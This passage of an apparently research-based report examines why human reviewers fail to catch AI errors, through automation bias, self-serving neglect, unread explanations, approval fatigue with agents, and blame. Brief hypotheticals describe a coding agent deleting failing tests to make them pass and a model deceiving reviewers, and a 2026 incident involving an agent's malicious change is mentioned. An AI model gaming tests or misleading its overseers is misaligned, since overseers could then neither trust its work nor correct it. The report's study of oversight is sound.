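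People made much the same decisions whether a machine or another human could correct them. When they could correct the machine, they took advantage of its bad decisions instead. Krügel and colleagues conclude that organisations should not rely too heavily on a human in the loop as a moral safeguard. They lean towards having the human decide and the machine correct.

This is more direct evidence about review than the die-roll studies, because participants could override and chose not to. More information would not fix this failure. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these people had enough power to prevent the harm but lacked fitting intentions. Training them to spot errors might even have helped them find more errors to exploit.

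Köbis and colleagues found something similar in a supplementary study, in which participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. They used the track records, which a careful person would also want to see, to find an agent that would cheat for them.

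Few reviewers profit directly from an AI's mistakes, but an employer can give them a similar interest. For example, if a benefits officer is paid according to how much money she recovers, she earns more when the AI wrongly finds fraud and less when it misses real fraud.

The detection rate can still look respectable in such a case. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors, half of which benefit the reviewer and half of which harm her. She corrects 24 of the 25 that harm her, but only 6 of the 25 that benefit her. Her detection rate is 60%, the same as the reviewer's in the worked example at the start. But 19 of the 20 remaining errors are in her favour, so she gives little protection to the people on the other side of those decisions.

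### Unread explanations

Many developers offer explanations of an AI's output, partly so that reviewers can notice when it has relied on something it shouldn't have, but this only works if reviewers read them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. According to Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026), 2,512 people reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

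Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1 if the borrower repaid, so their interest matched the lender's. Before deciding, many of them could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, roughly 80% asked for the prediction but only about 45% asked for the explanation.

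Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction, which could help them earn the dollar, but less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that avoidance of the explanation rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. This implies that about 45% of people on the fixed bonus avoided the explanation, compared with about 54% of those whose bonus depended on repayment.

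People with a stake in repayment seem to have specifically avoided finding out whether the AI had marked a borrower down for being female or not white. A dislike of extra reading would not explain the difference between the two bonus groups, because that difference almost vanished in an arm of the experiment where borrowers' profiles gave odd or even phone numbers in place of race and gender. Chan had planned this arm in advance and described it in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). The difference also shrank when participants read that the explanation would concern purely financial factors, and was largest when they read that it might involve race and gender.

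Some of them had reason to expect that this discovery would make it harder to do what they wanted. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people who read such an explanation still went along with the AI.

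The bonus also accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. Nearly half of the people on the fixed bonus skipped the explanation too, although they earned the same whatever happened to the loan. Some may have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable decision, and others may have been in a hurry or not curious. On these figures, an employer who removed every financial reason to skip the explanations would still find that many people didn't read them.

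The avoidance resembles that of Dana, Weber and Kuang's deciders, and reluctance to make an extra click is less likely to explain it here, because Chan's participants had to say whether they wanted the explanation. Köbis and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis of wilful ignorance by Vu and colleagues as part of the evidence that people cheat more readily when doing so harms their self-image less. But the loan officers were deciding about fairness, not looking for mistakes. An explanation that shows a model used race does not show that its prediction was inaccurate, and someone who avoids finding out whether the model used race might still want to know whether its prediction was wrong.

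Choosing not to know did not protect people from others' disapproval. In a later stage of the experiment, participants could reduce the bonus of a loan officer who had earned money by accepting a biased recommendation. The average penalty was 13.3% of earnings, and it was 51% higher for loan officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

### Not seeing what an explanation is for

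Chan ran a second experiment that removed the conflict between fairness and money. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, which might have been the reason for the label. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason.

They then learned, at no cost, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a full-time professional certificate. That should have made the explanation more valuable, because it was the only way to find out whether the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap. If so, the AI had misread a harmless fact and participants could discount the label; otherwise, the label still deserved attention.

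Participants nonetheless offered 25.6% less for the explanation than they had before. Perhaps they felt they already knew enough. After a short tutorial on the reasoning, their offers rose by 23.7%. Many of them could therefore follow the argument but had not come up with it themselves.

This looks like a mistake rather than an excuse, because the participants had no selfish choice to protect, but it is still a serious problem for human review. One of the better arguments for human review is that the reviewer knows things about the case that the AI doesn't, such as why an applicant was out of work. To use that knowledge, she needs to know whether the AI's output depends on that part of the case. Chan's participants wanted this information less when it had become more useful to them.

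The two experiments therefore suggest different remedies. A tutorial may help reviewers who underestimate the value of explanations, but it won't do much for those who already understand that value and avoid an explanation because they suspect what it contains.

### From instructing an AI to reviewing one

Köbis and colleagues' participants told a machine what to do but did not approve its reports before those reports took effect. A reviewer, by contrast, has a specific output in front of her. A loan officer who signs a rejection knows that she is rejecting somebody. She can avoid learning why the AI recommended rejection and whether it was right to, but she can't easily claim that she didn't know what it recommended.

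So the very low honesty with the dial probably overstates how far reviewers would go. The roughly nine-point difference between Chan's two bonus groups is a more realistic guide to the effect of a modest financial interest, because those participants received a recommendation, could choose to see an explanation, and could override the recommendation. But their bonuses were tiny, and they had no queue of other cases, manager or career to think about.

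A reviewer who wants an excuse also has an advantage over someone who gives instructions. People in the die-roll task had to do something to get a false report, even if it was only turning a dial, but a reviewer can just agree with a convenient error. She didn't start the wrongdoing, and she can blame a system that her employer chose and told her to use.

*Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a 2021 review by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, distinguishes four roles in which a machine can affect people's ethics: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. A reviewer's AI is partly an adviser, because it recommends something, and partly a delegate, because it does work she would otherwise do. The review concluded that AI advisers and role models might not yet corrupt people more than humans in those roles do.

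Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave people advice written by either a language model or a human. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether a model or a human had written it, and telling them the source made no difference. Labelling a recommendation as AI-generated is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make a reviewer more suspicious of it when it suits her.

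Many people now both instruct an AI and review its work. A programmer might tell a coding agent to make failing tests pass, then approve its changes. If the agent deletes the tests, she can say she never asked for that, and if she approved the changes without reading them, she can also say she didn't know.

A small change to the die-roll task would show how much the review adds in such a case. After participants set the dial, the researchers could show them the program's ten reports next to the actual rolls and let them correct the reports before payment. If most people corrected the false numbers, requiring people to look at the output would be a fairly good remedy for vague instructions. If they left the numbers alone, as Krügel and colleagues' results suggest many would, they could no longer say they hadn't known what the machine would do.

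## Why reviewers who mean to check still miss errors

A reviewer who fully intends to catch an AI's mistake, and has nothing to gain from it, can still miss it. The usual explanation is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found among doctors using decision-support software. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist confirms a bleed that a program has wrongly marked on a scan. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when the radiologist overlooks a real bleed because the program marked nothing.

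Errors of commission are common in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites a study of software that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Human review often fails to catch problems that the system missed, because organisations tend to send reviewers only what the system has flagged. A benefits officer who checks claims that a computer has marked as fraudulent never sees the fraud it missed, so she can't catch it however carefully she works.

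### How attention and trust drift

Complacency is the habit of watching an automated system less closely because it usually works. A new reviewer may start by checking everything, but errors are rare, so most of her checks turn up nothing, and her other work has deadlines. She begins to spend less time on the AI's outputs and notices fewer of its errors, which makes the AI seem more reliable to her than it is.

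Distraction only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that a heavy mental load made automation bias worse, but that the bias also occurred when people had only one task. People also defer more when an output is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. These are often the outputs that organisations most want a human to review.

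A run of correct outputs can make even experts too trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

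Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so the drop overstates the harm the wrong ones did. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed.

A calculation made for this report shows how a run of correct outputs can mislead a reviewer who reasons well. Suppose she starts with an estimated error rate of 10%, held about as firmly as if she had seen one error in ten outputs. After n correct outputs, her estimate is 1/(10 + n). After 20, it is 3.3%, the rate at which the reviewer in the earlier worked example stops checking. If the AI's true error rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that the first 20 outputs will all be correct. In that case she stops checking an AI that still needs checking, and is then unlikely to find the errors that would change her mind.

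Real people revise their beliefs more slowly than this. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy varied by task. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have. If the reviewer above revised her beliefs at half speed, she would need to see about 80 correct outputs in a row before she stopped checking. But she would also be slow to become suspicious again if the AI got worse.

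Participants also carried their trust from one task to the next. Those who rated the AI ten points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next. People can therefore come to trust an AI with difficult work because it did easy work well.

### When a better AI gets less effort

Relying more on a more accurate AI is often sensible, but it can leave an organisation with worse decisions. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, models how this happens, using a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to interview. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. Examining the case herself always reveals the right answer, but it takes effort, which the model values at C, between 0 and ½ on the same scale. After seeing the AI's signal, she examines the case only if her probability that the candidate is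 good lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, she is sure enough to go along with the AI.

Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI leaves her 75% sure that a candidate is good, she looks for herself and gets the decision right. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, she doesn't look, and she is wrong about 15% of such candidates. Her expected payoff still rises, from 0.80 (1 for a correct decision, minus 0.2 for the effort) to 0.85. Her employer doesn't benefit from the effort she saves and gets less accurate decisions. In the model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, falls as the AI improves, and becomes perfect again only as the AI approaches perfection.

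Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software job that needed strong mathematics. He built the CVs from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that they were told was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 CVs were for practice, with feedback on each decision, and the main analysis covers the other 32.

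| AI's accuracy on its own | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Accuracy score out of 10 | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The figures for recruiters with an AI are estimates that adjust for differences between the groups. The score out of 10 accounts for how confident recruiters were, so a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

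Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each CV than those with the 85% AI, a clear difference. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The experiment therefore shows that people work harder with a weaker AI, but not that a good AI makes them work less than they would alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI didn't click significantly more often to reveal more of the CV, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the AI's recommendation.

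The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Recruiters with the 75% AI did slightly better on the ten-point score than those with the 85% AI, but the difference was borderline significant (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The two groups did not detectably differ in whether they made the right decision (p of about 0.5). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the weaker AI.

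The results in the table are also hard to explain mainly by inattention. Recruiters with the 85% AI got about 26% of their decisions wrong. If they had accepted every recommendation without checking, they would have got 15% wrong. At least 11 of the 26 percentage points must therefore come from overriding correct recommendations. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overrode it about 15% of the time.

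Dell'Acqua's model leaves out this kind of error because it assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right, whereas the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. The experiment does show that replacing an AI that was 75% accurate with one that was 85% accurate did not detectably improve the final decisions.

More recent work suggests that people can put in less effort and still override the AI too often. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the value of their own judgement. A reviewer may therefore skim a case because the AI seems sure, then overrule it on a hunch.

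### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Automation bias is harder to fix because reviewers can miss errors even when they look for them. Recchia and colleagues tested people who had time to look and knew that the AI made mistakes. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its own answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the model's 75%.

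Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. This detection rate of 37.5% overstates their skill at catching errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants made progress themselves, by catching the model in a contradiction or combining its answers to different questions. These techniques are less promising when a model is consistently wrong, and useless when it is good at deceiving people.

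The second study gave reviewers much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's reasoning again led to the right conclusion 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written.

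Freelancers without the list got 74% right and those with it got 73%, so the list did not help. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also got 73%. With or without the list, freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer became more confident in it after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among a later group of 39, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

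Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. They suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not the conclusion depended on it. If an AI's answer contains six claims and only the decisive one is false, a conscientious reviewer who checks three at random has a 50% chance of finding all three true. She then has more reason than before to believe a wrong answer.

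The freelancers moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not following it blindly. The errors could also be found. Two of the ten people without an AI answer got about 88% and 90% right, better than all 106 who had one, although another two got only 50% and 58%. With only ten people, these extremes may be partly luck. Both models date from 2023, and a newer one might make fewer errors but argue for them more convincingly.

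### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an output is right should usually say so and pass the case to someone who can. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people largely stop saying they don't know when an AI offers them an answer.

Researchers asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in text online, so that their AI model would get them wrong. In one experiment, 310 people could answer each of six questions or decline. Those without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for AI advice, which was always wrong.

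Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. In the experiment that reminded people of these terms before every question, payment had a small effect:

| Share of questions declined | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 32% | 41% |
| AI advice available | 2% | 8% |

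With payment, people also asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3) and gave more correct answers (16%, compared with 11%). But 76% of their answers were still wrong, which would have cost each person about 36 cents over the six questions. Paid participants without AI would have lost only about 3 cents. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

Across the experiments, unpaid participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have given up answers they could have got right. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

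Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was so often wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI was likely to get wrong. A person who has found AI models reliable on other subjects may reasonably expect them to know about films. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. The experiments are better evidence that people don't notice when an AI is answering questions outside the area where it is reliable. Reviewers need to notice this, and neither a fluent answer nor a small bonus helped people do it.

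Professional knowledge gives doctors some protection against AI errors, but not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice improved their chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably meaning the odds), while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without any. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their results: despite this training and choice, doctors whose recommendations included deliberate errors diagnosed less accurately than those who received error-free ones.

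### Do people and AI decide better together?

These failures would matter less if reviewers still made better decisions overall than the AI alone, but older research was discouraging. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they judged both its accuracy and their own poorly. Seeing the score also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky.

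The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but to gain when creating content. Studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Beating the better of the two is a demanding test, because a person working with an AI can do better than they would alone without doing better than the AI would alone.

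The result for decision tasks is more worrying because those tasks are closer to what a reviewer does. Someone drafting a text with an AI can keep its good sentences and rewrite the bad ones, but a reviewer of a yes-or-no decision has to accept or reject the whole thing. She benefits from the AI's strengths only if she can tell when it is wrong.

Some apparent successes also depended on people knowing things that AI models have since learned. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse if they had more than one exchange with the model. They think people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works well when people know things the model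 doesn't, but it requires no skill at spotting the model's errors, and it becomes less useful as models learn more.

Recent medical trials are more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than students without one or the model alone. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial of AMIE, a medical AI system. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported claims. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE caught most of its hallucinations, and the assessments they made with it contained fewer errors overall.

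Many of those hallucinations were easy to check. In one, AMIE reported a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention, so a cardiologist could catch the error by reading the report. AMIE also tended to correct itself when asked. Court staff can similarly check a default judgment against a list of legal requirements. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had to judge unfamiliar legal and surgical arguments, and 20 minutes of research gave them no comparable way to settle the question. The contrast suggests that reviewers do best when the evidence needed to refute the AI is in the file and they know how to read it.

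### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents make the reviewer's job harder because they act in many steps and may ask for approval at each one. A programmer might approve a command to read a file, another to install a package, and another to send data to a server. Each command can look harmless, even if together they leak a password.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests during a job, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. There is a 63% chance that at least one is harmful. If the programmer catches 60% of harmful requests, there is still a 33% chance that she approves at least one harmful request. Reading every request for 30 seconds would take her an hour and 40 minutes, which may be more time than she wanted to spend on the whole job.

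It is hard to tell from a high approval rate whether a programmer is paying attention. In this example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests on average, and one who read nothing would approve 100%. To find out whether its programmers were reviewing requests, a company would have to check whether they rejected the harmful ones.

Biswas and colleagues saw trust carry over between tasks, which is a particular problem with agents. A programmer who has watched an agent rename a hundred files correctly may then trust it to alter a database, although success at the first task is little evidence that it can do the second. The requests may also look identical on the screen, with the same two buttons.

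Besides approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues warn that losing skills makes people worse at overseeing agents. Fatigue makes a programmer less likely to examine a given action. If she has stopped writing code herself, she is also less likely to recognise a harmful action when she does examine it. Fewer approval prompts would reduce her fatigue, but they would not restore her skill and might give her less practice.

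A remedy for fatigue also has to keep the prompts that matter. If an agent asks only about actions it classifies as risky, the programmer has fewer requests to read and more time for each. But she won't see a dangerous action the agent has wrongly classified as safe, which brings back the error of omission. She may also take the absence of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Sometimes a person outside the review arrangement catches the problem, as when an outside maintainer refused an agent's malicious change in a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute. Such a person has not spent the day approving the agent's requests, and may know the project well enough to see that a plausible change doesn't belong in it.

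### Telling inattention from self-serving neglect

An approval record usually can't show whether a reviewer missed an error through inattention or chose not to look for it. In both cases she may have approved the output in four seconds without opening the file. A long inspection doesn't reveal why she missed the error either, as the experience of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers shows.

A better sign is whether her mistakes depend on who benefits from them. An organisation could compare how often she misses errors that help her with how often she misses equally visible errors that harm her. If she is inattentive, the two rates should be about the same. If she catches nearly all the errors that would cost her money but few of those that would earn her some, inattention is a poor explanation.

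This comparison won't work if she only wants to finish early or avoid a difficult decision, because approving any output then serves her equally well. A more revealing test is to let her choose between two equally short summaries, one that includes the decisive fact and one that leaves it out. As with Larson and Capra's two folders, knowing and not knowing must take the same effort. A reviewer who is only tired should have no reason to prefer the summary without the fact, so if she regularly chooses it, she probably doesn't want to know the fact.

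Changing one condition at a time would give stronger evidence. If errors fall when the organisation halves a reviewer's workload without changing her interests, she was probably overloaded. If they fall when it removes her bonus for quick approvals or favourable outcomes without changing her workload, her interests were probably part of the problem. Many reviewers will respond to both changes, because a heavy workload also gives them a convenient excuse.

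A reviewer who tries to catch errors but misses them needs fewer cases, more relevant knowledge, or a better way of seeing the evidence, such as recording her own answer before the AI's appears. Offering her money for accuracy may help a little, but the freelancers still grew more confident in wrong answers despite a $15 bonus. Punishing her for every missed error could make her override more correct outputs without making her better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

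More time and clearer evidence will help much less when the reviewer benefits from the errors. Her employer has to remove the benefit, give the decision to someone with no stake in it, or hold her accountable for the errors she lets through.

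## Who feels responsible and who gets blamed

After a reviewer approves an AI's error, people may disagree about how responsible she is. A benefits officer who approved a false finding of fraud may feel that the computer made the decision, while her manager blames her for signing it. Either of them could be wrong. Faas and colleagues draw on philosophical accounts in which a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if her actions contributed to it and she understood the situation well enough. These conditions closely resemble causal power and epistemic access in Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight, which also requires self-control.

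An officer may therefore deserve little blame if she has no access to the claimant's file or if the agency ignores her objections. But not knowing what was in the file is a poor excuse if she could have opened it and chose not to.

### How much of the decision is hers

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision that she makes with a machine:

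responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the reviewer's decision and Y is the AI's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of her decisions, which measures how hard they are to predict. H(X|Y) measures how hard they are to predict once you know the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 0, and one who ignores it scores 1.

Suppose an AI recommends approving half of all cases, and the reviewer overrides a tenth of its recommendations to approve and a tenth of its recommendations to reject. Her score is 0.47. The score would be the same if she picked those cases by rolling dice, so it measures how much she decides, regardless of whether she decides well.

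In two laboratory experiments, people's ratings of their own contribution closely tracked the predicted scores, except among people who were much worse at the task than the system. These people followed the system less than they should have, so they took on too much responsibility, which hurt their results.

Other people may judge a reviewer very differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where an operator gets an alert when a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty. He then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty, and the flush ruins the milk. But the system sends about 144 correct alerts a day, so 99.975% of alerts are correct.

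Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was full about 90% of the time. But even when an operator suspects a false alarm, the container has a 99.8% chance of being empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels, while climbing up to check an empty one costs about 750 in lost production. Checking a suspicious alert therefore costs 748 shekels on average and saves about 11. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a score of zero.

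The researchers then described a case to five people at the factory. An operator had obeyed a false alert on a busy morning, at a cost of 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all held him fully or almost fully responsible. Some said he should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation leaves out that option, which costs less than climbing a ladder. But the expected loss from the average alert is only about 1.3 shekels, so consulting someone about all 144 alerts would hardly be worth the cost either.

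The study had only one person in each job, so it illustrates the disagreement but can't show how common it is. Douer and colleagues compare the disagreement to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Hindsight may also contribute, because the managers were judging one disastrous alert and not the thousands that operators had been right to obey. A reviewer who follows a very accurate AI is in much the same position as those operators.

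### Having a choice and feeling responsible

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had only one of the six actions left to choose made better decisions but felt less responsible for the unavoidable final crash. They also saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash, and felt they understood the situation less well. Their sense of responsibility therefore matched the causal and epistemic conditions fairly well.

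Among the other participants, people with six actions felt more responsible for that crash than people with one because they had made a choice, even though it made no difference.

Felt responsibility also did not differ detectably between people who chose from six actions and people who chose from two. Faas and colleagues see this as promising, because a designer could remove dangerous options without making overseers feel less responsible. But they warn that a designer could exploit it by leaving overseers a useless second option. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because that could not save the drone.

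The experiment presents a trade-off between accuracy and responsibility, and which matters more depends on how good the AI is. In the worked example at the start, the reviewer added errors when the AI was accurate and removed them when it was poor. Taking away her choice can therefore make sense when the AI is very reliable, but the organisation then has no good reason to hold her responsible for the result.

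It is also unclear whether participants shifted the responsibility they no longer felt onto anyone else. They did not hold the AI's developer significantly more responsible when they could take only one action, and the paper is inconsistent about whether their ratings of the AI's responsibility changed. The experiment was a simulation without real consequences, and people may feel differently about a crash that injures someone.

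Feeling responsible may not make people act, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

### Blaming the AI or blaming oneself

When people do something wrong with an AI's help, they may judge themselves more leniently than they would judge someone else. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three studies in which 1,259 people judged imaginary cases.

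In the first study, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner chose an "Assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good), people rated themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0, a small difference. They also thought the car had slightly more agency when it was theirs (3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.5). Dong and Bocian treat agency as a stand-in for responsibility, which they did not measure directly.

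The second study gives stronger evidence. In it, 587 Americans imagined that they or someone called Riley consulted an AI adviser, Delphi, about dividing $10 with a stranger, and then kept $8. If Delphi had called this split ethical, participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley (−11.6 compared with −20.8). If Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 compared with −12.9). The AI's approval gave them an excuse for keeping more. If reviewers think the same way, they will forgive themselves more easily for approving an AI's error than for wrongly overriding the AI.

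Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies, they asked 1,801 people to imagine a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The team paired a person with a partner, either an AI or another person, and nothing indicated which of them had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the person's).

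In every study, the person got a larger share when the partner was an AI. In the fourth, 601 participants imagined either that they were in the team themselves or that someone called Jo was:

| Average share of responsibility, out of 100 | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own share | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Jo's share | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Having an AI partner added 9 or 10 points to the person's share, but participants still favoured themselves, giving themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave Jo. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Dong and Bocian compared people's judgements of themselves and others, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI partners with human ones. People can find it harder to blame an AI than a colleague, and still blame the AI more for their own mistakes than for someone else's.

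However, participants favoured themselves about as much with a human partner as with an AI, which counts against the idea that an AI gives people a special opportunity to excuse themselves. Dong and Bocian may have found signs of such an opportunity because of the role the AI played. Delphi specifically approved the selfish split, and the Tesla was driving when it hit the pedestrian, so people could blame the AI for something definite. The bank's AI had done nothing in particular, and people may have assumed by default that the human was in charge. In the second bank study, participants did see the AI as less free to act, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility they gave the human. But they rated its freedom after assigning responsibility, and may have been justifying a judgement they had already made.

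The scales also differed, because on the slider, giving the AI less responsibility meant giving the human more, whereas Dong and Bocian's participants could condemn the human without excusing the machine. The seriousness of the harm is a less likely explanation, since Nyilasy and colleagues found nearly the same results whether the team had put wrong file numbers on applications or falsified clients' finances, although neither is as serious as hitting a pedestrian.

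People also disagreed more about teams with an AI, so a reviewer can't be sure whether others will blame her or the machine. In the second bank study, most answers about two humans were close to an even split, while answers about a human and an AI were far more spread out. In the first study, participants with an AI partner took 47.8% of the responsibility on average, so they still put slightly more than half on the AI.

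A person who hands a decision over completely to a machine may get more sympathy if it turns out badly. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that after a bad outcome, observers judged the person who had delegated the decision more favourably if a machine had caused the failure than if a human had. It found no such difference when the outcome was good.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisations that built and deployed it.

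*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. US crash investigators found that the software had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's own software was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

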